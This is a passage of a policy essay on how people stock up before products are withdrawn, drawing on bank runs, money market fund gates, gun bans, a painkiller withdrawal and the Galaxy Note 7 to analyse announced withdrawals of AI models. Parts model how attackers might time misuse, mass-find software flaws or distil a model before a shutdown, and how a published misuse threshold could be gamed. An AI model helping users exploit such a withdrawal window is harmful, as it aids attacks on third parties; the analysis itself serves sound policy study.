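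How long a list of software flaws stays useful depends on how quickly defenders find and fix them. Suppose someone finds 10 serious flaws a day for 14 days, or 140 in total. If defenders independently find and fix 1% of the remaining flaws each day, 57 will remain unfixed 90 days after access ends. If they fix 3% a day, only 9 will remain. Defenders can also scan for flaws during the notice period, so two weeks' notice could make some software safer if they scan more than attackers do and users install the fixes promptly.

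A rush of this kind would be hard to see in total traffic. If each flaw took 5,000 requests to find, finding 10 a day would take 50,000 requests, less than 2% of Alibaba's reported peak. The provider would have to look at what people were asking for. Classifiers have a better chance of catching these requests than distillation through ordinary coding tasks, because the requests concern the dangerous subject directly.

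### When the weights are already public

Someone who downloads open weights gets the whole model, including abilities they haven't thought to test, without having to choose tasks or train a student model. Microsoft's WizardLM 2 reappeared online after the company deleted it in April 2024. Its largest version had 141 billion parameters, or 282 gigabytes at two bytes each, and could be downloaded in about 38 minutes over a one-gigabit-per-second connection.

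Microsoft gave no notice before withdrawing the model, so no announcement could have prompted a rush to download it. A single early download would have been enough to make it available again, and its licence let others redistribute it. There was little sign that the model was dangerous, so the companies that host models had no strong reason to refuse the new copies. They might well refuse copies of a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, but private copies would still survive.

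In May 2025, under pressure from payment processors, the model-sharing website Civitai announced a ban on image-generation models made to imitate real people. Many were small add-ons that let a larger image model reproduce one person's face, and people had used them to make sexual images without that person's consent. Civitai gave the original uploaders a short time to retrieve their models before removing them.

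In July 2025, 404 Media reported in *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* that other users had copied more than 5,000 of the models to Hugging Face, a larger site for sharing AI models. Volunteers had begun organising the archive on the chat service Discord in May, when Civitai first hinted at stricter rules, and they sped up after Civitai announced the ban.

This archive is the most direct evidence of people hurrying to save AI models before a withdrawal. It was a coordinated response to the news, and its organisers stepped up their work when the threat became definite. It is weaker evidence of how many people took part, because a few volunteers with a script could have copied all 5,000 models. We also don't know how many of the models people would have backed up without the ban. But each saved model was a complete working copy, so it didn't take many people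 to undo much of the withdrawal.

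## Can a withdrawal set off something like a bank run?

The volunteers who archived Civitai's models hurried because a ban was coming, not because other people were copying too. If anything, each volunteer had less to do when others joined in, since one saved copy of a model is enough. In a bank run, each customer has more reason to rush when others rush, so a run can ruin a bank that would otherwise have survived. If AI users behaved like those customers, use during a notice period could rise well above what the stocking-up formula predicts, because the formula treats each user's decision separately.

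### How a run can ruin a sound bank

Diamond and Dybvig (1983), in *Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity*, built the standard model of a run. Diamond (2007), in *Banks and Liquidity Creation*, explains it with an example in which 100 people each deposit $1. The bank invests the money in long-term assets, which return $1 per dollar if the bank sells them early and $2 if it holds them to the end. Of the depositors, 25 will need their money early and 75 can wait. Nobody knows in advance which group they will be in, and the bank can't check afterwards who really needs the money.

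Anyone who held these assets directly would get only $1 if they needed cash early. The bank offers a kind of insurance against that by paying $1.28 to people who withdraw early and about $1.81 to people who wait. If only the 25 withdraw early, the bank sells $32 of its assets to pay them. The remaining $68 doubles to $136, which is enough to pay the other 75 people about $1.81 each.

If everyone withdraws early, the bank owes $128, but its assets would fetch only $100. If n people withdraw early, each person who waits gets 2 × (100 − 1.28n) / (100 − n) dollars.

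| People who withdraw early | Payment for withdrawing early | Payment for waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | $1.28 | $1.81 |
| 40 | $1.28 | $1.63 |
| 56 | $1.28 | $1.29 |
| 57 | $1.28 | $1.26 |
| 70 | $1.28 | $0.69 |
| 100 | $1.28 for the first 78 people | $0 |

A depositor who can wait does better by waiting if they expect 56 or fewer people to withdraw early, and by withdrawing at once if they expect 57 or more. Either expectation comes true if everyone shares it, even though the bank's investments are the same in both cases.

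In this example, a run starts only if depositors who expected 25 early withdrawals come to expect more than 56. Because that is a large shift, Diamond thinks a run needs a trigger that nearly all depositors see and believe others have seen, such as a newspaper story about the bank. Even depositors who know the story is false may withdraw, because they expect others to believe it.

Goldstein and Pauzner (2005) point out in *Demand–Deposit Contracts and the Probability of Bank Runs* that the model doesn't give the probability of a run. In their version, the bank's investments may fail, and each depositor gets a slightly inaccurate private signal of how likely they are to succeed. A depositor whose signal is bad enough withdraws whatever others do. A depositor with a slightly better signal knows that many others have probably seen worse ones and will withdraw, so this depositor withdraws too.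 The same reasoning extends to still better signals, but Goldstein and Pauzner prove that it stops at a single threshold. Depositors who can wait withdraw if their signal is below it and stay if it is above.

For example, suppose the bank's condition is a number from 0 to 100, the threshold is 50 and signals are wrong by up to 2 points. If the true condition is 52, only the 25 people who need cash withdraw. At 49, three-quarters of the others see a signal below 50, so about 81 people withdraw in total. At 48, everyone does. A small piece of bad news can therefore make everyone withdraw, even though most of them would have stayed if they had expected the others to stay. Promising a larger early payment raises the threshold, which makes runs more likely.

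### The test for a run on an AI model

A run differs from ordinary stocking up in that each person's gain from acting early rises when more people act early. Economists call this strategic complementarity. In Diamond's bank example, the gain from withdrawing early is −$0.53 when 25 people do so and +$0.59 when 70 do. In the stocking-up formula, the gain doesn't depend on other people's requests.

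For fear alone to start a run, the gain from hurrying must change from negative to positive as more people hurry. If it is already positive when nobody else hurries, people will stock up anyway, and other people's haste can only make them stock up more. The gain does not have to keep rising, however. Goldstein and Pauzner note that the reason to withdraw is strongest when the bank is just about to fail. In the example, the gain peaks at about $1.27 when 78 people withdraw. If all 100 do, it averages $1.00, because some people reach the counter after the money has run out.

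Most announced AI withdrawals would not meet the conditions for a bank run. If the provider has spare computing capacity and keeps to a fixed end date, one customer can make a million requests without reducing what others can use. Users might still hurry because they see others hurrying, but they would gain nothing by it.

Scarce computing capacity can change this, but only if early use leaves less for later. Suppose a model can process 1 million large jobs a day and the provider queues any excess. With 14 days' notice, the model can finish 14 million jobs before the cut-off. If customers submit 800,000 a day as they need them, someone with a job for the last day can safely wait. But if other customers submit 14 million jobs on the first day, those jobs take up the whole notice period, and any submitted later won't run. A customer who expects this should submit everything immediately, just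 as a depositor who expects a bank run should withdraw immediately.

If the provider rejects excess requests instead of queuing them, a rush on the first day uses up only that day's capacity. The model can process another million jobs the next day, and the people served early no longer need it. Unlike in a bank run, heavy early use then gives others a reason to wait.

Heavy use could also lead a provider to end access sooner, for example because it needs the computing capacity for another product. Claude Fable 5's July deadlines carried a weaker version of this risk, since heavy use could have left Anthropic with too little capacity to grant the next extension. But Anthropic kept moving the deadlines back, so the people who hurried were probably just stocking up.

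Rival developers might copy a model because they expect their competitors to. Suppose copying costs a company 6, including the legal risk, and brings in 5 if no rival copies the model. The company would then leave it alone. But if a rival does copy it, the company loses 8 in sales if it doesn't copy and only 1 if it does. Copying now saves 7 at a cost of 6, so the fear that a rival will copy is enough to start a race. Competition can also reduce the value of a copy. If a copy were worth 10 to the only company that had one, and still 7 when a rival had one too, each company would copy the model whatever the other did.

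The distillation campaigns against Claude look more like this last case, since each company apparently found copying worthwhile without a deadline. The companies may also have been racing each other, but Anthropic's figures can't show whether one sped up because another did.

### When a fund may block withdrawals

Money market funds are a better test than banks because, under a rule once in force, investors could tell in advance when they might lose access to their money. These funds collect cash from companies and households, lend it for short periods and let investors withdraw on demand. Prime funds lend mainly to banks and other businesses. In 2008 one prime fund lost money on the bank Lehman Brothers, and investors withdrew money from prime funds generally.

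In response, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US funds, approved a rule in 2014 that took effect in October 2016. If a fund's weekly liquid assets (cash and investments it could turn into cash within a week) fell below 30% of its total assets, the fund could block withdrawals for up to 10 business days, known as a gate, or charge a fee of up to 2%. The SEC hoped that a pause would let a panic pass. Funds had to publish the percentage every day, so investors could see how close each one was to 30%.

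*Liquidity Restrictions, Runs, and Central Bank Interventions* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2021) recounts that some economists, including Cipriani and colleagues, argued that the power to block withdrawals could cause a run before any fund used it. Suppose a fund has $100 million, of which $35 million is liquid. If investors withdraw $8 million, the fund has $27 million in liquid assets out of $92 million, or 29%, and may block further withdrawals. A company that needs its cash to pay wages on Friday can't risk that. It has reason to leave as soon as it expects other investors to withdraw $8 million, even though the fund could pay out several times that amount.

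This seems to contradict Diamond, who shows that blocking withdrawals can prevent a run. In his example, the bank announces that it will pay only the first 25 people who come early. Everyone else is sure to get $1.81 by waiting, so they have no reason to come early, and the bank never has to turn anyone away. But this works because the bank knows that exactly 25 people will need cash. If the number varies, the bank may turn away people who need it. Diamond acknowledges that drawback, which matters more at money market funds, where many investors keep money they expect to need soon. These investors have the strongest reason to withdraw before the fund blocks withdrawals.

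The same difference matters for AI. A business that can manage without a model for two weeks has little to fear from a temporary suspension, but one that runs its customer service on the model might leave at the first sign of a suspension, or save as much as it can beforehand.

### What happened in March 2020

The rule faced its first severe test when Covid-19 reached the United States. In the two weeks from March 9, 2020, investors withdrew $96 billion from the prime funds that serve institutions, about 30% of the funds' assets. Li and colleagues used daily data to test whether investors withdrew money faster from funds closer to the 30% threshold. They compared each day's flows with the fund's liquid share two days earlier, the latest figure investors could see. They adjusted for the fund's returns, costs, size, age, holdings and links to a bank.

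In the month before the crisis, a fund's liquid share had no clear connection with withdrawals. During the crisis, funds with a liquid share 6.5 percentage points lower had extra daily withdrawals of 0.9% of their assets, about a third of the average daily outflow. The connection was strongest for funds whose liquid share was already below 40%. Among those funds, the same difference was associated with extra daily withdrawals of about 2%.

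Li and colleagues tested whether investors were simply avoiding funds that were short of cash, regardless of gates. They looked at how much of each fund's money would be available within a day, which should matter to an investor worried about cash at least as much as the weekly figure. Unlike the weekly figure, the daily one could not trigger a gate or fee, and it had no effect on withdrawals. To account for the possibility that withdrawals were driving the weekly figure, they used the part of it that came from loans already due for repayment during those two weeks, and the result held.

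Their comparison with 2008, when funds had no such gates, is less convincing. Investors withdrew a similar share of assets in that crisis, but withdrawals did not accelerate at funds with a low liquid share. However, funds did not have to report weekly liquid assets in 2008, so Li and colleagues had to estimate them from other data. Investors may not have reacted to a low liquid share because they did not have the figure.

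Frightened investors took out about 30% in both crises, which also suggests that the gates did not cause most of the withdrawals in 2020. The threshold probably worsened a run that was already under way, especially at funds close to it. The SEC's *Money Market Fund Reforms* (2023) reports that some funds with plenty of liquid assets also had large withdrawals.

No fund closed a gate or charged a fee during the crisis. Only one fund's liquid share fell below 30%, and that fund kept paying investors in full until it decided to close down in July. The extra withdrawals near the threshold were therefore a response to restrictions that were never imposed. The run stopped after the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, started lending against the funds' assets on March 23, which let them pay investors without using up their cash. Flows recovered most at funds with the lowest liquid shares, as one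 would expect if investors there had been most afraid of losing access.

### The regulator removes the threshold

The SEC (2023) ended the arrangement in July 2023 by removing the power to impose temporary gates and cutting the link between liquid assets and fees. It also raised the minimum share of weekly liquid assets from 30% to 50%, so that funds would have more cash to meet withdrawals.

Much of the evidence came from the industry. J.P. Morgan's fund business told the regulator that the institutional clients it surveyed saw 30% as a minimum that funds must not fall below. To stay above it, some fund managers sold long-term assets in markets where trading had almost stopped, while keeping the cash they were supposed to use in an emergency.

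Other firms wanted to keep gates and let each fund's board decide when to use them, with no published threshold. The SEC rejected this because the possibility of a gate would still worry investors, who would know even less about when one might come. A fund that is closing down can still block withdrawals permanently.

Institutional prime funds now have to charge a fee when a day's net withdrawals exceed 5% of their assets. The SEC considers this harder to anticipate than the old threshold, because an investor can't tell from yesterday's withdrawals how many people will leave today. Someone who expects a panic tomorrow could still leave today to avoid the fee, but for a company that needs its cash, a fee does less harm than a gate.

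Fees can have the same problem. *Preventing Runs with Redemption Fees* (Huang and Keister, 2023) shows in a mathematical model that investors often have reason to run before a fee that starts when liquid assets fall below a threshold. *Redemption fees and gates in the lab* (Kiss, Rosa García and Voellmy, 2025) tested fees and gates in experiments where participants could withdraw before a restriction began. According to the journal version, gates did not make participants less likely to run, but fees helped a little after some time.

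### A published misuse threshold

An AI provider could create the same problem by announcing what would make it shut a model down. Suppose it promises to shut the model down after confirming 1,000 serious cases of misuse, and it publishes the running total. If the total is 700 and rises by 10 a day, the shutdown is 30 days away.

One attacker would like to use the model on day 20, when better information about the target will be available. Using it then would be worth 10, while using it today would be worth 7. If the provider has shut the model down by day 20, the attacker must use a substitute worth 3.

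| Misuse cases per day | Days until shutdown | Value of waiting | Value of acting today | Gain from acting today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30 | 10 | 7 | −3 |
| 14 | 21 | 10 | 7 | −3 |
| 16 | 19 | 3 | 7 | +4 |
| 20 | 15 | 3 | 7 | +4 |

The attacker's best choice changes at 15 cases a day. Waiting is better if the attacker expects other malicious users to carry on as before, but acting today is better if they seem likely to double their use. Acting today also adds to the total number of cases. An attacker who is unsure does better by acting today if the chance of others doubling their use is above 43%. With a fixed shutdown date 30 days away, other users' behavior would not affect this choice, because the model would still be available on day 20.

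A run of this kind would mostly bring forward misuse that would have happened anyway, because the provider shuts the model down after 300 more confirmed cases whether they take 30 days or 15. The run would add some misuse if the provider needed time to confirm cases. With a five-day delay, another 100 cases would occur before the shutdown at the doubled rate, compared with 50 at the normal rate. Legitimate users would suffer more, since they would lose 15 days they had counted on for finding a replacement.

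Harmless use could also push the total up. If the model handles 100 million requests a day and the provider wrongly counts one in 10 million as serious misuse, mistakes alone add 10 cases a day. A rush by ordinary customers would bring the shutdown closer by adding mistaken cases, which would give other customers a reason to hurry. A competitor could send harmful requests on purpose to get the model withdrawn. The provider might also become reluctant to classify cases as serious once the total got close to 1,000, just as the fund managers sold the wrong assets to stay above 30%.

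### Keeping the trigger secret

The provider could publish only the running total and keep the threshold secret. Suppose it does, and users think the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 700 and 1,300. At 10 cases a day, the total will reach 900 by day 20, so the attacker sees a one-in-three chance that the provider will have shut the model down by then. At 20 a day, the chance is two in three.

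| Attacker's gain from acting today | Others carry on as before | Others double their use |
|---|---|---|
| Published threshold of 1,000 | −3 | +4 |
| Secret threshold | −0.7 | +1.7 |

Secrecy makes the attacker's decision depend less on what other people do, but it does not remove the incentive. It also lowers the tipping point from 15 cases a day to about 13, because even a modest rise in misuse might now end access. Hiding the running total as well would make it harder for users to tell when others were hurrying. They would have to rely on rumours, account bans and service problems, and could easily mistake an ordinary outage for the start of a shutdown.

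A secret trigger also prevents businesses from planning around the threshold, so cautious ones may leave a model that the provider never withdraws. Outsiders can't check whether the provider kept its promise, and the provider could quietly raise the threshold when a shutdown would be expensive. Diamond sees a similar weakness in letting a bank decide when to suspend withdrawals, because depositors have to believe that it will act at the right time. He thinks a deposit insurance law works better partly because it commits the government in advance. An AI provider could show its threshold to a regulator without publishing it, which would make the promise harder to break, but customers still wouldn't know the threshold.

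## Do people stock up before dangerous products are banned or recalled?

A provider has to decide how much notice to give before a withdrawal, whether or not it reveals what would trigger one. Governments make the same decision when they ban guns or medicines. They often keep records of individual sales or prescriptions, so researchers can see what happened to demand during the notice period. Canada gave gun buyers almost five months, New Zealand gave them five days, and British patients had nearly three years to give up a dangerous painkiller.

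### Canada's handgun freeze

On May 30, 2022, the Canadian government introduced Bill C-21, which would stop nearly all individuals from buying, selling or importing handguns. People who already owned one could keep it. Canada registers every handgun, and a buyer must apply to transfer the registration, so applications are a fairly direct measure of demand.

Individuals applied for 89,575 transfers between May 30 and July 19, an average of 1,756 a day, according to police figures obtained by TheGunBlog.ca, a site that campaigns for gun owners. The busiest day was June 2, three days after the announcement, with 7,277.

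The size of the rush depends on what counts as normal. The site puts the earlier average at 307 a day. *Regulations Amending Certain Regulations Made Under the Firearms Act* (Canada Gazette, 2022) gives the government's estimate of 48,000 transfers a year to individuals, or about 132 a day. That seems to be an average for 2010 to 2020, so it may miss more recent growth.

| | Site's baseline | Government's baseline |
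|---|---|---|
| Normal applications per day | 307 | 132 |
| Expected over 51 days | 15,700 | 6,700 |
| Actual | 89,600 | 89,600 |
| Rush | 73,900 | 82,900 |
| Months of normal trade this equals | 8 | 21 |

Demand was about 6 to 13 times normal, which is far too large a jump to be seasonal and much larger than the 130% rise in fishing before the Phoenix Islands closure.

The number of handguns in the country grew much less. The Canada Gazette reports 246,058 transfer requests from May 23 to September 27, including those from businesses and museums, but only a modest increase in requests for newly imported or manufactured guns. According to the *2022 Commissioner of Firearms Report* from the RCMP, the national police, the number of registered restricted firearms, most of which are handguns, rose by about 74,000 in 2022, compared with 55,000 the year before. Most of the requests must therefore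 have been for guns already in Canada.

The national total of registered handguns doesn't show whether people stocked up, because shops have to register their handguns too. When a customer buys one from a shop, the total stays the same but one more gun is in private hands. According to the Canada Gazette, shops had far fewer handguns left by October.

Newcomers may have made up a large part of the rush. The police described 28,905 of the applications as first-time purchases, and TheGunBlog.ca interprets this to mean that people who had never owned a handgun did about a third of the buying. If that is right, the pattern differs from the Phoenix Islands, where the boats that already fished there the most also increased their fishing the most. Canada also had many potential newcomers, since about 276,000 people owned handguns before the bill, while more than 700,000 had a licence to buy one.

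### Closing the gap between announcement and ban

Canadian officials responded to the rush by announcing on August 5 that they would ban handgun imports from August 19. JURIST's *Canada temporarily bans handgun imports* (2022) reports that Mélanie Joly, the foreign minister, said this would stop shops from restocking, "slowing the run on handguns". BTPM's *Canada temporarily bans handgun imports ahead of total freeze* (2022) also describes the import ban as a response to people buying before the freeze. Global Affairs Canada's announcement, *Canada puts in place temporary handgun import ban* (2022), gives the related aim of bringing the effect of the freeze forward.

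It is hard to tell how much the import ban helped, since TheGunBlog.ca had already reported that sales were slowing because shops had run out of new models. Import figures don't settle the question either, because nearly all of the period they cover came before the bill was announced on May 30. CTV News' *Canada banning importation of handguns through regulations* (2022) reports that Canada imported $26.4 million worth of pistols and revolvers from January to June, 52% more than a year earlier. Importers may have expected a crackdown, since the government had promised in 2021 to act on gun violence, or demand may have been growing anyway.

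The freeze on sales took effect on October 21, through a regulation that did not need the bill to pass. The government had presented the regulation to Parliament on May 30, but the law required it to wait 30 sitting days, and Parliament's summer break lengthened the wait. Officials skipped the usual publication of a draft because they thought further delay could endanger the public. They also agreed to keep processing any request submitted before October 21, which was fair to people in the backlog but meant that buyers only had to apply before that date, however long processing took.

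On March 15, 2019, a gunman attacked two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand. Prime Minister Jacinda Ardern promised tighter gun laws the next morning, and sales at gun shops jumped the same day, according to *'Panic buying' of guns ahead of ban* (Walters and Reid, 2019). The NZ Herald contacted gun shops three days later and found signs of a general increase in demand, though many shops refused to comment and some had stopped selling the guns most likely to be banned.

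On March 21, Ardern announced a ban on military-style semi-automatic weapons and an interim order that took effect at 3pm that day. She said the order would "restrict the potential stock-piling of these guns" while officials drafted the law, according to Scoop's *NZ bans military style semi-automatics and assault rifles*. Under the order, buyers needed police approval, and Ardern told them there was no point in applying, RNZ's *PM Jacinda Ardern says New Zealand will ban all military style semi-automatic* reports. The government could act this quickly because existing law let it reclassify weapons by order. The supporting rules, New Zealand Legislation's *Arms Amendment Regulations 2019* (2019), are also dated March 21 and took effect at 3pm.

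The order left no time between the detailed announcement and the restriction, but Ardern's first promise had already given buyers five days' warning. No national sales figures for those days appear to have been published, so we can't say whether New Zealand's rush was smaller than Canada's, though it was certainly shorter. But Canada's busiest day came only three days after the announcement, which suggests that even a very short gap can be long enough for the heaviest buying.

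New Zealanders also had less to gain from stocking up. The Firearms Safety Authority's *2019 firearms law changes* describes how the government required owners to give up the banned guns and compensated them through a buy-back. In the stocking-up formula, a Canadian who bought a handgun could expect to keep nearly all its value, so s was close to 1. For a New Zealander who expected the government to collect the gun, s would have been close to zero. On the first morning, though, nobody knew how the law would apply to guns people already owned, and some hurried to buy anyway. The prospect of compensation may also have reduced the money later buyers risked losing.

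### Manufacturers hurry too

Manufacturers also had time to react before the US ban on assault weapons took effect in September 1994. The ban covered certain military-style semi-automatic guns and magazines holding more than 10 rounds, but people could still own and resell those made before it took effect. This gave manufacturers good reason to make as many as they could beforehand.

Roth and Koper (1999), in a study for the US Justice Department, examined the market for guns covered by the 1994 federal assault weapons ban. While politicians debated the ban in 1993 and 1994, prices of the affected guns and magazines rose by more than 50%, because dealers and collectors were betting that the guns would become valuable once nobody could make more. But manufacturers increased production, and in 1994 they made more than an extra year's supply of the banned guns and legal substitutes. After the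 ban, prices fell almost to where they had started and stayed there until at least mid-1996, so people who had bought at the peak as an investment lost money.

Manufacturers soon sold legal guns very similar to the banned ones, so by the formula ordinary shooters had little reason to stock up. The speculation shows that people will also buy something they don't need if they expect to sell it for more later, a motive the formula leaves out. An AI model's saved outputs could also attract speculators, since companies have already bought transcripts of conversations with Claude.

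The rush did not immediately put more assault weapons in criminals' hands. Police requests to trace assault weapons, a rough measure of their use in crime, fell by about 20% in 1995. *Impact of the 1994 Federal Assault Weapons Ban on Gun Markets* (Koper and Roth, 2002) suggests that many criminals could not afford the guns at the high prices around the time of the ban. Collectors and dealers also seem to have held much of the extra stock, at least at first. This offers little reassurance about AI, because someone who saves a million answers, unlike a collector selling a gun, can give copies to any number of people and still keep the originals.

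### A painkiller that doctors stopped prescribing

Co-proxamol was a prescription painkiller that combined paracetamol with a weak opioid, and an overdose was unusually likely to kill. Between 1997 and 1999, it was involved in 766 suicides in England and Wales, about a fifth of all suicides by drug poisoning. On January 31, 2005, the chairman of the UK's Committee on Safety of Medicines told doctors in a letter that the drug would be withdrawn.

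In its letter *Withdrawal of co-proxamol products and interim updated prescribing information* (2005), the Committee on Safety of Medicines told doctors not to start new patients on co-proxamol and to move existing patients to another painkiller at their next routine review. Patients did not have to stop at once, but they were supposed to return unused tablets to a pharmacist. The committee wanted the drug withdrawn within 6 to 12 months. The MHRA's *Co-proxamol withdrawal* (2007) explains that the regulator later allowed until the end of 2007 to give patients time to switch.

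Co-proxamol prescriptions fell steeply in the first six months of notice, even though patients could have used the time to ask for extra tablets and store them. In *Effect of withdrawal of co-proxamol on prescribing and deaths from drug poisoning*, Hawton, Bergen and colleagues (2009) estimated that prescriptions over the three years of notice were about 59% lower than if the 1998–2004 trend had continued. They caution that a straight-line trend fitted the prescribing data poorly, so the exact percentage is uncertain, though it is clear that prescriptions fell.

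Deaths fell too. The original paper estimated that the change prevented 295 suicides in those three years. After the national statistics office corrected errors in its records, Hawton's *Erratum* (2011) lowered the estimate to 226, which was 48% of the suicides expected without the change. Including accidental poisonings, there were 268 fewer deaths than expected.

| Year | Stage | Deaths from co-proxamol | Deaths from seven other painkillers |
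|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | Before the announcement | 230 | 233 |
| 2005 | Notice period | 157 | 254 |
| 2006 | Notice period | 81 | 287 |
| 2007 | Notice period | 61 | 209 |
| 2008 | After withdrawal | 34 | 257 |
| 2009 | After withdrawal | 26 | 267 |
| 2010 | After withdrawal | 10 | 257 |

*Suicides, deaths of undetermined intent and accidental poisonings in England and Wales involving a single drug, with or without alcohol.*

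The yearly counts come from *Six-Year Follow-Up of Impact of Co-proxamol Withdrawal in England and Wales* (Hawton, Bergen and colleagues, 2012), which also examined whether people substituted other painkillers. Doctors prescribed more of several of them, including 23% more co-codamol and 16% more paracetamol over the six years. Deaths involving the other painkillers did not change significantly. The best estimate was 8 more per quarter, against 25 fewer from co-proxamol, so about two-thirds of the benefit would remain even if substitution caused the whole increase. But the 95% confidence interval ran from 7 fewer deaths to 24 more, so the study can't rule out much greater substitution. Overall suicides did not fall, possibly because a recession began in 2008.

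### What doctors could do that gun officials could not

Patients could stock up on co-proxamol only if a doctor agreed to prescribe more. Doctors had just received a letter saying that the drug was dangerous and no better than paracetamol, and they had nothing to gain from prescribing extra. They also could not start new patients on it, so the announcement did not attract new users, and routine reviews moved some existing patients to other treatments. A longer notice period gave doctors more time for these reviews, so it could reduce use without giving patients more opportunity to hoard.

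Doctors could have cut back on prescribing co-proxamol decades earlier. The committee first warned them about it in 1985, but they kept prescribing it widely. In 2005 they got clear instructions and an end date for the licences, which is probably why they then prescribed less. People who control access to a product don't necessarily reduce its use just because they know it is dangerous.

Canada's experience supports this. Officials had to approve every handgun transfer, but until October 21 they checked whether the buyer was eligible, not whether the buyer needed a handgun. Applications came in faster than staff could process them. From then on, officials could approve a transfer only for narrow reasons, such as work, protecting someone's life, or training for an Olympic shooting event. Had Canada introduced that test on the day of the announcement, its officials would have controlled access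 more like the British doctors did.

The provider of a hosted AI model is already a kind of gatekeeper, because it can refuse any account. But a provider that only checks payment details and blocks obviously harmful requests is closer to the Canadian officials before October. A doctor also knows the patient and sees each prescription, whereas an AI provider would have to judge thousands of accounts within a few weeks.

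### Tablets at home and a long exception

In the three years before co-proxamol lost its licences, 299 people in England and Wales died after taking it. Hardly any of those deaths can be blamed on a rush to stock up, since prescriptions were falling, but some happened because the long notice let patients keep getting the drug.

Ireland took the same painkiller, sold there as Distalgesic, off the market in January 2006. *Use of analgesics in intentional drug overdose presentations to hospital* (Corcoran, Reulbach and colleagues, 2010) reports that sales to pharmacies fell 99%, from about 40 million tablets in 2005 to 500,000 in 2006. Hospital visits for intentional overdoses involving the drug fell more slowly. Compared with 2003–2005, the rate was 72% lower in 2006, 84% lower in 2007 and 94% lower in 2008. Corcoran and colleagues think the delay may reflect tablets that people still had at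 home.

If deaths in England and Wales had followed the Irish pattern from their 2004 level of 230, there would have been about 115 over three years instead of 299. A sudden withdrawal might have prevented around 180 more deaths. This is a rough estimate, because it applies a trend in non-fatal overdoses to deaths and assumes that patients in both countries had similar amounts of the drug at home. It also leaves out any harm to patients who would have lost their painkiller without time to find another. But it suggests that extra exposure can be harmful even when an announcement reduces use immediately.

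The Irish sales figures also show no obvious sign of stocking up before the withdrawal. Sales grew by 4–6% a year until then, apparently including 2005. However, annual totals might not reveal a surge in the last few weeks, and sales to pharmacies don't show how many tablets patients kept. Patients could have built up supplies at home through ordinary prescriptions, much as Claude Fable 5's early users built up session logs without expecting to lose the model.

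Some use continued in Britain after the notice period ended. Doctors could still prescribe co-proxamol as an unlicensed medicine, on their own responsibility, for the small group of patients who could not find an alternative. Officials meant this exception for existing patients, but it had no end date. Eighteen years later, the Bennett Institute's *Co-proxamol* (2025) found that doctors were still starting new patients on the drug. More than 200 people had died from co-proxamol poisoning since its withdrawal, and the National Health Service was spending about £2 million a year on it, roughly half as much as before the regulator acted. Spending may be a poor guide to the number of tablets, because unlicensed medicines can cost far more.

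### Recalls and the Galaxy Note 7

When a product is recalled, most people who already own it don't return it or get it repaired. Staff at the US Consumer Product Safety Commission reported in 2017 that consumers had acted on only about 6% of the recalled products they owned. The rate across the whole supply chain was 65%, because manufacturers and shops are much better at removing unsold stock. Some owners never hear about a recall, and others probably decide that a cheap product isn't worth the trouble.

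Samsung got far more of its Galaxy Note 7 phones back. It stopped selling the phone on September 2, 2016, two weeks after launch, because batteries were catching fire. Some of the replacements caught fire too, and Samsung ended production in October. The US recall eventually covered 1.9 million phones. Owners could get a refund or another phone, and Samsung could send warnings directly to the phones.

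Samsung then made the remaining phones less useful in stages. In early November, when US owners had returned nearly 85% of the phones, it announced an update that would stop the battery from charging beyond 60%. By December 9, owners had returned more than 93%, leaving up to about 130,000 phones unreturned, and Samsung announced a second update that would stop the phones from charging at all. Verizon, a major US phone company, at first refused to distribute the second update because it might leave customers without a phone in an emergency during the holidays.

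The 60% limit may have persuaded some owners to give up their phones, but we can't tell how many, since airlines had also banned the Note 7 and more owners would have returned theirs over time anyway. We also can't tell from the recall whether people would have rushed to buy the phone, because Samsung halted sales when it announced the problem. The case is more useful as evidence about people who hold on to a product. A small group kept using the phone until Samsung switched it off, despite the fire risk, the refund and good alternatives.

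An AI provider can limit a hosted model in the same gradual way without waiting for customers to install anything, but the limits would not affect outputs that customers have already saved.

### Which differences mattered

The cases vary in several ways at once, so five of them can't show how much each difference contributed.

| Product | Who was mainly at risk | Could people keep it? | Who controlled sales during the notice period | Substitute | What happened |
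|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canadian handguns | Other people and owners | Yes | Officials checking eligibility | Other types of gun | Very large rush |
| New Zealand semi-automatics | Other people | No, after the buy-back | Shops, under existing rules | Less powerful or slower-firing guns | Rush of unknown size |
| US assault weapons | Other people | Yes | Dealers, under existing rules | Very similar legal guns | Prices and production rose |
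| Co-proxamol | Patients | Until they used it up | Doctors told to move patients off it | Several painkillers | Use fell at once |
| Galaxy Note 7 | Owners and people nearby | Samsung disabled it | Samsung, which had stopped sales | Many similar phones | Most owners returned it |

Some simple explanations don't fit all these cases. People can store both tablets and guns, so durability does not guarantee a rush. A good substitute doesn't always prevent one, since US dealers and collectors bid up the prices of guns that soon had legal near-copies. An approval requirement doesn't always prevent one either, since many Canadians bought handguns even though an official had to approve each transfer.

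The Canadian and US cases fit the prediction that people will stock up on durable goods they can keep using after a ban. The co-proxamol case suggests that this pattern may not hold when someone controls each sale and has clear instructions to reduce use. That explanation is more convincing than one based on patients' fear, because most patients were taking the drug for pain as directed and the committee had told them there was no cause for alarm. GPT-4o is another reason to doubt the fear explanation, since some users tried hard to keep the model even though its critics thought it endangered its users.

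Personal danger probably still deters people when it is immediate and obvious, as with a phone that may catch fire in a pocket. A model that can help with cyberattacks or biological weapons mainly endangers other people. Its ordinary users may feel no personal risk, and malicious users may want to cause that harm. Telling users how dangerous the model is would therefore give them much less reason to stop using it than Samsung's customers had to stop using their phones.

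A dangerous new model is also closer to the guns than to co-proxamol on the other variables, especially because most requests go through without anyone asking whether the user needs that model. Companies that buy advanced chips before an export ban are in a similar position. During a notice period, a provider can't do much about how long outputs stay useful or how good the substitutes are, but it can decide who can still use the model and for what.

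## What did companies buy before export cut-offs took effect?

Unlike most gun buyers and patients, who act alone and with little planning, a large company can follow the politics for years and spend billions of dollars on stockpiling before a government decides anything. US export controls, which bar suppliers from selling certain technology abroad without a licence, have repeatedly given Chinese companies reason to plan and stockpile this way. They could see that they might lose chips they had no good replacement for, much as a rival developer might expect to lose a model it is copying.

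### Huawei's 120 days

Huawei, a Chinese maker of phones and telecoms equipment, designs many of its own chips. In 2020 it depended on TSMC, a Taiwanese contract chipmaker, to produce them. The US government had blacklisted Huawei in May 2019, so American suppliers needed a licence to sell to it, but TSMC could still make its chips. On May 15, 2020, the Commerce Department extended the licence requirement to any factory that used certain US equipment to supply Huawei with chips Huawei had designed.

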